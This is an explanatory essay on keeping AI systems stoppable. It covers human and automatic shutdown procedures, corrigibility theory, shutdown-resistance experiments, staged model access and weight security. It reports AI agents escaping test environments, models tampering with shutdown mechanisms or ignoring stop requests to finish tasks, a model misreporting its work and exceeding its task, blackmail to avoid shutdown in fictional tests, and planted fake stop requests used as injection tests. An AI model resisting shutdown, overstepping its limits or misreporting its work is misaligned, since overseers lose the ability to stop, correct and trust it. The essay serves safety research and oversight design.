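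A shutdown that depends on a person can be no more reliable than that person. If the on-call engineer misses one alert in 20, the shutdown will fail about 5% of the time even if the switch always works. OpenAI is working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if the staff it alerts do not respond within a short time. This resembles the fail-safe principle behind train brakes, because the lack of a response triggers a stop.

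These calculations cover random faults, not a system that interferes with its own shutdown. Such a system could leave the mechanism alone during every test and disable it only when somebody needed it, so even a perfect test record would provide little evidence about that risk.

### Who may stop a run?

When OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that a suspicious test could continue, they were in effect waiting for proof that it was dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts go straight to its safety, security and research teams, which are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI adds that the people it alerts can end the experiment themselves.

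OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took days to reach Hugging Face, but too slow for Knight, which lost its money within 45 minutes. If serious harm takes only seconds, people cannot act in time, so the shutdown has to be automatic. OpenAI says its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

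Pausing on weak evidence can be sensible. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a pause costs $20,000 in idle chips and staff time, while letting a real break-in continue costs $5 million. If *p* is the chance that the alert is real, pausing is cheaper on average when *p* × $5 million is more than (1 − *p*) × $20,000, which means when *p* is above about 0.4%. In this example, responders should pause even if they are 99% sure that the alert is false.

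The result depends on pauses causing little loss. Developers can limit lost work by regularly saving a training run's progress. If stopping could hurt people, as in the hospital example, responders would need stronger evidence.

Staff may hesitate even when the calculation clearly favours stopping. The disruption from a pause is immediate and is blamed on whoever ordered it, whereas nobody sees the accident it prevented. An engineer may also doubt that she has the authority, or reasonably want to understand the problem before she touches anything. Knight's technicians, for example, kept diagnosing the problem while the losses grew.

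People can also dismiss valid warnings. Mediafax reports that some alerts about outside access at OpenAI looked harmless because the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, even though its requests had left the isolated environment. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its automatic warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

One remedy is to let any of several people order a stop. Suppose two engineers are on call, and each independently misses 5% of alerts. If either can stop the run, the stop fails only if both miss the alert, which happens 0.25% of the time. If both have to agree, the failure rate is almost 10%. A two-person rule is therefore unsuitable for emergency stops, although it makes sense for restarts, where delay is usually safe. A malicious employee could abuse the power to order stops alone, so developers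 might limit that power to reversible pauses of particular runs and require more approval for shutting down a whole data centre.

### Restarting

Salem's operators restarted the reactor after the first failure without knowing that its automatic shutdown was broken. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants to have a procedure for reviewing each unplanned shutdown before restarting. OpenAI made a similar mistake in early July, when it resumed its cyber tests before its leaders understood how the agents had been working together.

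After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restarted its research one workload at a time, checking whether each could safely resume and giving priority to safety research. It also promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart. Anthropic had taken a similar approach during an overhaul in April 2026, when it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and issued a new certificate before it was reinstated.

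A good restart rule specifies who decides and what evidence they need. Ideally, that person is not responsible for the project's deadline. The rule must also cover what happens to the model. Business Standard reports that OpenAI will not resume training the model from the September incident, even though its training was already correctly penalising the behaviour. That decision is easier to defend than resuming with better barriers alone, because the model may have learned something from its success.

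### Practice in reactors and cockpits

Nuclear plants and airlines decide before an emergency who has the authority to act. At American nuclear plants, a licensed operator who believes the reactor's safety is in jeopardy is responsible for shutting it down and does not need a manager's permission. Many airlines let either pilot call off a landing, and the other pilot is expected to climb away first and discuss the reason later.

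Before each take-off, an airliner's crew calculates a decision speed from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. The crew can still stop on the runway below that speed, but above it they normally continue even if an engine fails, because braking would be more dangerous than flying. AI operators could prepare in the same way by listing the irreversible things an agent could do, estimating how quickly it could do each one, and identifying those that people would be too slow to stop.

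Airline pilots regularly practise aborting take-offs in simulators, and American nuclear plants hold a full emergency exercise with state and local authorities every two years. These drills test both the equipment and whether people know what to do. An AI developer could hold one cheaply by raising an unannounced alert about a harmless run and timing how long it takes to stop every copy. Such a drill might have revealed the confusion at OpenAI before September.

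A reactor has measurable limits on temperature and pressure, and engineers know from physics roughly what happens beyond them. An alert about an AI agent, however, often depends on how someone interprets its reasoning, which leaves more room for argument. Rules set in advance are therefore more valuable for AI, because staff will have less firm evidence when they have to decide.

### When a company stops itself

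The staff on duty can decide to stop a single test, but a company's leaders have to decide whether to stop its main research programme, which costs far more. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of the month. OpenAI acknowledges that the pause was only partial, because some research resumed under stronger controls.

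OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards came at "great cost" but gives no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates of $4 million to $15 million just for the computing used to investigate the break-in. The extra monitoring adds a continuing expense.

After the September incident, OpenAI imposed a wider pause. It stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. OpenAI's reasoning, quoted in Business Standard, was that the safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false, so OpenAI could no longer rely on that safety case to justify running the models. Developers could usefully write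 down such assumptions for every major run and commit to stopping the run if one of them fails.

A company can also decline to release a finished model. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Astra sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

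NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. This is normally an improvement, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face partly because they would not give up on tasks they could not solve. The time condition was easy to meet for Astra because testers found the problem before any customer had the model.

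These decisions show that a leading developer will sometimes accept substantial delays for safety. They are weaker evidence of what it would do under greater commercial pressure, because OpenAI chose when to pause and what would count as fixed. Developers can also change their voluntary commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back a promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A developer that pauses alone may fall behind a less careful one, which is one reason some people want governments to have the power to order a stop.

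### Plans for a loss of control

Company procedures depend on somebody still being able to stop the system. Since 2025, several researchers have written plans for emergencies in which it is unclear whether anyone can. Gruetzemacher (2026) surveys this work in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. In two plans from RAND, Somani and colleagues emphasise readiness within organisations and coordination between them, and Boudreaux and colleagues cover the institutions that a response would need. Gruetzemacher considers the most specific plan so far to be a playbook by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

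Gruetzemacher's own plan covers catastrophic cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly. None of the incidents of 2026 came close to this. For accidental emergencies, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, the plan recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market falls, because breaking the connection between the agents ends the problem. In an adversarial emergency, a system deliberately resists control and adapts to each countermeasure, so the plan recommends that authorised officials escalate step by step.

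The plan grades both kinds of response by severity. At the lowest level, operators might isolate one system or use an automatic kill switch. At the next, governments might divide up national networks or cut off computing power. At the highest, they might shut down electricity supplies and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher argues that circuit breakers could be put in place now with relatively little political difficulty, whereas the more drastic measures need national-security legal authority. The plan requires responders to remove the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise the emergency can start again.

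This structure is sensible, but it leaves out detection and verifying what happened, which took up much of the time in the real incidents. It also requires responders to tell whether they face an accident or an adversary. Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to revise its account of why its models had attacked real companies, and an emergency team will not have that long.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which the same difficulty came up. Participants played the US president's senior advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought that present capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue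 agents had spread that widely. They also wanted a detailed plan in place before any such crisis.

The first response should therefore make sense whatever the cause. Isolating the affected machines, cancelling their credentials and preserving the records would help against an accident, a human attacker or a hostile AI system, and operators can authorise all three steps in advance. Officials could then investigate the cause before choosing among the more drastic measures, which could do serious damage if chosen on a wrong guess.

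## Would a capable system allow itself to be switched off?

A shutdown mechanism can break at random, but a capable system might also interfere with it. Researchers use the term shutdown resistance for any behaviour by which a model avoids or interferes with a shutdown. An unfinished task can be enough to cause it, even if the model has no fear of death or ill will towards people.

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

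The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system will tend to preserve itself whatever its goal, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes an example from Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, of a machine with the goal of fetching coffee. Russell reasons that a sufficiently intelligent machine will understand that it fails if someone switches it off on the way, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and so the goal of fetching coffee creates a further goal of disabling the switch.

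Suppose a robot delivers coffee 95% of the time if nobody stops it, and there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off first. With a working switch, the chance of coffee is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Disabling the switch raises it to 95%. A robot that compares actions only by the chance of coffee will therefore disable the switch. It places no value on its own survival, so once the coffee has arrived it has no reason to resist being switched off.

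Here, saying that a system has a goal or preference means only that it acts as if it had one. Simple programs have goals in this sense and still stop when told to. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues explain in *Corrigibility* (2015) that trouble starts only when a system is capable enough to consider alternatives to stopping, such as disabling its shutdown code, misleading its programmers or building new systems without an off switch.

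The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument proves less than its supporters claim. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) points out that the argument shows that staying on helps with one goal, whereas a system may have several. A robot that wants both to fetch coffee and to respect people's wishes has a reason to stop when somebody asks. A global catastrophe would also badly damage many goals, so a system with such goals has a reason to accept a shutdown that prevents the catastrophe. The argument needs further assumptions about what a system values, and how strongly, to predict that it will resist shutdown.

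This correction is fair, because the coffee argument identifies a pressure towards resistance that other influences can outweigh. One example is the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that kept trying to quit its impossible exercise. But developers who want a system to accept shutdown have to supply such an influence themselves, and several researchers have tried to work out what it could be.

### The off-switch game

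One candidate is doubt about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*, which may be positive or negative. It has three options:

- **Act at once**, bypassing the person, which is worth *U*.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
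- **Defer**, by proposing the action and waiting. The person, who knows *U*, then either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off.

A person who never makes mistakes will allow the action if *U* is positive and stop it if *U* is negative. Deferring is therefore worth whichever is larger, *U* or 0. Since the larger of the two can never be less than *U* and never less than 0, its average can't be less than the average of *U* or less than 0. Writing E for the average over everything the robot thinks possible:

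E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. So the robot never does worse by deferring to such a person, and it does better whenever it is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad.

Suppose the action is deleting a batch of the person's old files. The robot estimates a 0.9 chance that this is worth +10 to her and a 0.1 chance that it is worth −20 because she still needs one of the files. Deleting them at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. Deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because she vetoes the deletion if she still needs a file. Her veto therefore prevents an average loss of 2.

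Real people make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the deletion is good or bad, so she sometimes blocks a good one or allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e*, which simplifies to 9 − 11*e*. This is more than 7, the value of bypassing her, only while *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18. A robot that estimates a higher error rate will expect to do better by bypassing her.

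The error rate the robot should accept from her falls as it becomes more confident. If it thinks the chance of a bad outcome is only 0.01, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it should defer only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. If it is certain that the deletion is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10(1 − *e*), so deferring gains nothing even if she never errs and is worse than acting if she sometimes does. A machine that is certain of its goal therefore has no reason to keep its off switch working.

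Sometimes it would be right for a machine not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a machine as unsure as possible about what people want, because such a machine would be of little use to them. The machine's uncertainty needs to match how much it doesn't know.

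*The Off-Switch Game* treats the person's decision as the robot's only source of information about *U*, and acknowledges that a robot with another source might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Later work has also found the result to be fragile. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the person is fallible, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone, though it may not be sufficient. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that a machine might not value learning, and that one that does might not be certain to learn what people prefer.

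The person may also know less than the machine. Suppose the machine can see from a server's logs that a repair is safe, while the person knows only that such repairs usually do damage. A sensible person would veto the repair, so the machine serves her better by going ahead without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when they have different information, a machine assisting a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid shutdown. Letting them exchange limited messages can even make the machine defer less often.

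A more basic problem is that the robot's idea of what is good for people may be wrong, and uncertainty makes it open to correction only on the questions it is uncertain about. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise everybody's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction if it does anything alarming. The system is unsure what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It still resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal.

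Developers don't build today's language models around an explicit estimate of *U*, so the game is more useful as a design principle than as a prediction of how those models will behave. It suggests that an AI system should treat an attempt to stop it as evidence that it has made a mistake.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares and colleagues call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. A corrigible system at least tolerates its creators' attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also makes sure that any new systems it builds are corrigible.

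Even a shutdown button is hard to design for a capable system. The simplest design rewards the system for its work if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. If the reward for shutting down is smaller than the reward for working, the system has a reason to prevent the press. If it is larger, the system has a reason to cause the press, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm the operators.

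*Utility indifference* makes a system value shutting down and continuing to run equally. If the system shuts down, it gets a reward equal to what it would have expected to achieve if nobody had pressed the shutdown button. It then shuts down when told to and won't sacrifice anything just to change the chance that the button is pressed. But Soares and colleagues prove that this design has two flaws.

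First, the system has no incentive to ensure that anything it builds will also shut down, because the compensation covers whatever it would lose by shutting down badly. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when the shutdown button is pressed.

The second flaw is that the system can have an incentive to cause its own shutdown. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the compensation for a press is 10. The system would then expect 10 either way, so it builds the arm. A more powerful system of this kind might arrange its own shutdown after any bad luck, and might do something destructive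 to make people press the button.

They argue that adding penalties for manipulation would not help much, because the system would search for kinds of manipulation that the penalties don't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. A good design would give the system no reason to resist, but they had not found one.

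Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows that the difficulty affects a much wider class of systems. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about agents whose preferences meet certain conditions, most of which look harmless:

1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
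2. An agent that makes enough distinctions to be useful will usually have one of these preferences.
3. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later.

The second theorem is the least obvious, but a simple example illustrates it. An agent discovers facts and prefers to find more of them. It can find between 0 and 5 facts in a short run, which ends in an early shutdown, or between 0 and 5 in a long one. That gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. If the agent ranks all outcomes consistently, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one of the two lengths and so has a reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Its consistent ranking and its preference for more facts make it useful, but they also make it hard to shut down.

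Thornley suggests dropping the condition that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Developers would train the agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that it would have no reason to lengthen its run by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad describes a 2026 test of this idea by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in a simple grid game with a button that delayed the end of the game. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each game length and showed almost no preference for short or long games.

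Thorstad objects that this remedy makes agents less useful. If a game can last two steps or five, such an agent chooses between the lengths at random, even when the longer game offers far more coins. A delivery robot equally indifferent to how long it operates might not charge its battery. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax and doubts that the evidence for shutdown resistance justifies accepting it.

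Thorstad also thinks the first theorem omits an important factor, the request to shut down. His dog wants to eat the foul things it picks up, but drops them when he tells it to. Similarly, an agent asked to shut down learns that people see a danger, and if it values their wishes, it will not be indifferent to defying them. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering with the shutdown button, but he worries that developers understand their systems too poorly to be confident that the dislike is strong and general enough. The theorems can't establish how reliably a particular model will comply with a shutdown request, so this has to be tested by experiment.

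### Making shutdown the goal

Russell wrote that machines would protect themselves given "more or less" any goal. Conitzer starts from an exception, a system whose primary goal is to shut itself down. Developers would also give it a secondary goal of doing useful work if it can't shut down. They would put it in a weak sandbox inside a much stronger one and place a shutdown button between the two. A system of modest ability can't reach the button, so it does the useful work. One capable enough to be worrying can escape the inner sandbox, and it then presses the button and shuts down. This is a version of Bostrom's tripwire, except that the system is trying to set it off.

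*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) had already defended a similar idea. The chief objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that a system whose goal is to shut down but that can't reach its off-button has a reason to manipulate people into pressing it. A shutdown reward that is too high fails for the same reason. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is not so serious, because a system with access to its own off-button will simply push it. This is less reassuring about a system that can't get out of the inner sandbox to reach the button but can still frighten its operators.

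Conitzer would make sure that every dangerous ability, including manipulation, also lets the system escape the inner sandbox. For example, the sandbox could contain puzzles about what people are thinking, which a system could solve more easily than it could manipulate its operators. He concedes that developers may get some of these judgments wrong. The system might also spend too much time trying to escape, shut itself down in some disastrous way, or escape only after years of useful work, when society had come to depend on it.

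He sketches a proof that the scheme would prevent dangerous systems, but it rests on strong assumptions. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level above which a system can reach the button. Developers must test a system between those two levels before they try anything stronger, and that system must press the button immediately. Developers must then stop building more capable systems. This last assumption depends on how people behave, and a company whose expensive new model keeps switching itself off would be under pressure to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

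### Palisade's experiments

The best-known experiments on shutdown resistance come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation that reported its first results in 2025. The full study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models.

The researchers gave each model a list of simple maths problems, which it had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown. Allowing the shutdown meant leaving the list unfinished. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown mechanism and went on to answer more problems.

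According to Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when given no instruction about it. Telling them in the user's message to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer version, which said to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, left Grok 4 at 67%. Adding that this instruction took priority over all others cut Grok 4's rate to 2%.

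Thorstad concludes that one model out of thirteen accounted for most of the problem. That reading may be too favourable, because it depends on where the instruction not to interfere with the shutdown mechanism was placed. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where an operator would normally put a standing rule. Across all the variations, some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite being explicitly told not to.

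Thorstad's stronger argument is that behavior on one simple task, with no harm at stake, is weak evidence of what a system would do in a catastrophe. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that training had not made several leading models reliably put a shutdown ahead of an unfinished task.

### Resistance or confusion?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, offered a less alarming explanation. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that Palisade's models had two conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority. The team rebuilt the experiment and read the reasoning of the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro model. When the model did not comply, it was looking for a way to finish the problems or save its answers. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of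 the puzzle.

The team then changed the instructions. Without advance warning, Gemini immediately accepted the shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs. It would have looked better in Palisade's study, because this team counted any other response as a failure, even a brief look around before complying. When the team told Gemini in advance to allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. It reached 100% when they also told Gemini that this came before everything else and explained how to comply.

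Gemini still complied 100% of the time when the team told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in more than 500 runs with the clearer instructions. Finally, the team went back to the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, as the coffee robot would have done after delivering the coffee.

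Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording in its own setup and confirmed that it worked less well. Palisade had found more resistance when it warned models that they would never run again after shutdown, although it considered that prompt especially unrealistic. Both groups therefore agree that small changes in wording have large effects. Google DeepMind does not claim that its instructions would work everywhere. It regards the behaviour as a real risk of accidents, but not as evidence that models pursue their own aims.

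A commenter on the post thought this missed the point. In the commenter's view, the models had worked out that avoiding shutdown was useful, and the clearer instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action a system might find useful. One of the researchers replied that the models were only trying to finish their task, which is different from a general drive to stay on.

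Google DeepMind has the better case about a survival drive, since a model with a strong one would be unlikely to accept being wiped just because the prompt was clearer. But the coffee argument doesn't depend on such a drive. A model that avoids shutdown because it hasn't finished its maths problems is doing what Russell's robot does. The disagreement matters less to an operator, who has to stop the system either way and may not have thought to tell it beforehand that shutdown takes priority over the task.

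### Models of 2026

Most newer models stop when asked, at least when they can check who is asking. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers inserted a request to stop at some point in each of a set of records of agents working on programming tasks, then looked at what the model did next. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the task had nearly used up its computing budget. A model that doubted a request could ask for a check of the request's digital signature.

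Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of stop requests on one standard set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real software developers. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 was never above 0.3%. The researchers also ran the two standard sets without the signature check. In another test, they hid fake stop requests in files and other data the agents were reading, and the correct response was to keep working. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the most non-compliance, in which agents work by typing commands.

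| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Wrongly stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

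Without the check, a model that ignores a request may simply be cautious. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests and all but one of the fake ones. Gemini obeyed nearly all the genuine requests and most of the fake ones, so anyone able to plant a file could often have halted its work. An operator who wants an agent to obey stop requests should therefore give it a way to recognise genuine ones.

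Suspicion does not explain every case. In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. After the budget warning, which included an instruction to stop immediately, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These explanations may not be the real causes, but they fit the pattern in Palisade's experiments, where unfinished work was the main obstacle.

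When the models had no signature check, the agent continued its task without refusing or asking for a delay in 77% of the responses that failed to comply. An operator who waited for a refusal would miss most of these failures, which is another reason to check that a system has stopped.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models, acting as judges, easily identified the standard tasks as tests but rated the developers' sessions about as test-like as records of ordinary use. Four of the seven models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with every request in those sessions. This is encouraging, but the judges' ratings don't show whether the tested models recognised the sessions as tests.

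The two studies measured different things, so these low rates do not show that newer models have overcome the behaviour Palisade found. Biyani and colleagues recorded how a model responded once it received a shutdown request, and gave it no opportunity to tamper with the shutdown mechanism. They acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals assigned as tasks, not harmful goals that a model might have acquired in training. There is some progress on more active resistance. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, write that models in fictional scenarios in 2025 would blackmail a user to avoid shutdown, and that Anthropic has since reported substantial improvement on those tests.

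Even at a failure rate of 0.3%, many copies of a model could fail at once, because they all share the same weights. If one copy ignores a certain kind of request during a certain kind of task, others in the same situation probably will too, and this could happen just when an operator needs to stop them all. Asking a model to stop is therefore no substitute for a stop mechanism that the model cannot interfere with.

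## Who may reach the system, and what may the system reach?

A model cannot interfere with a stop mechanism it cannot reach, so reliable shutdown depends partly on access control. Access control also determines who can use a model and who can copy its weights. Each limit makes accidents or theft less likely, but it also hinders legitimate work.

### Releasing a model to some people first

In April 2026, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that the company justified the restriction by citing the model's ability to find and exploit serious software flaws. A limited release gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

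In June, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer blocks, and only invited organisations can use it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the two have identical weights. They therefore differ only in the software around the model and the rules about who gets an account, so a mistake in either could give a member of the public the restricted version.

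OpenAI has also divided its customers into tiers. SC Media describes OpenAI's plan to offer "enhanced capabilities" only to qualifying customers who work in cyber defence. According to tokenfeed's *OpenAI gives security researchers a model that actually hacks*, the public version of GPT-5.5 refused to write working attacks on known software flaws. A middle tier wrote them for defensive research. The top tier, which could also run an attack against a test server, was open only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure.

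Vetting helps only if everyone has to go through it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview on the day Project Glasswing began, through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* probably describes the same case. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a digital key and used models outside their assigned work. This access remained open for several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview running without the classifiers that block dangerous biology.

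Anthropic did not notice the problem until an outside tip alerted it, and then contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners carefully, but that did not keep out people who came in another way.

### Conditions for outside testers

Outside testers need versions of a model with fewer protections, so developers have started to set conditions for this access. Anthropic's August practices include a sealed environment, written limits and a live monitor. Anthropic also asks testers to let the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox before the real test. It asks them to do this offline, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and to instruct the model to stop and report if it gets out. Testers are also asked to confirm that each task has a solution.

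Another condition is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence becomes false if somebody leaves a connection open, as happened in Irregular's tests, while the first still tells the model what to do when the tester is wrong about the environment.

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised only to give testers recommended controls for higher-risk work. A developer can enforce such conditions by withholding the model, but it also has to check that its own staff follow them.

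### The people who can copy the weights

A customer who misuses a model can lose the account, but a thief who copies the weights can keep using them indefinitely. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that the thief also avoids the cost of training and pays only the much smaller cost of running the model. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4, whereas running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The thief also needs to know the model's basic design, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

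RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Basic access limits, records of access, logins that need more than a password |
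| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person; software that lets staff use weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; four independent layers |
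| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in use by the product; eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much the attacking state wants the weights. SL4 is meant to stop operations that a top intelligence service could carry out more than 100 times a year, and SL5 is meant to stop the handful it cares about most. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It also warned that strong security in one place doesn't make up for weak security in another. A guarded data centre doesn't protect the weights if a researcher has left a second copy on a poorly protected server.

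The main reason to go beyond SL2 is that it doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. An insider may be a disgruntled employee, but an outsider using an employee's stolen login is hard to distinguish from an insider. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a company could not secure the weights without cutting that number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

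To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of becoming a thief or losing control of an account. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.5% a year. With 30 people, it is about 0.3%. If the company adds a two-person rule, so that a theft requires two compromised people, the chance falls to about 0.5% for the group of 1,000 and about 1 in 230,000 for the group of 30.

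In this example, requiring two people to approve each request protects a system with 1,000 users nearly as well as limiting access to 30 people without that rule, so a company that can't do its research with 30 people has an alternative. But the calculation assumes that people go wrong independently. One convincing fake email could compromise two accounts, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. The rule works best when the second person has to understand the request and has no stake in granting it.

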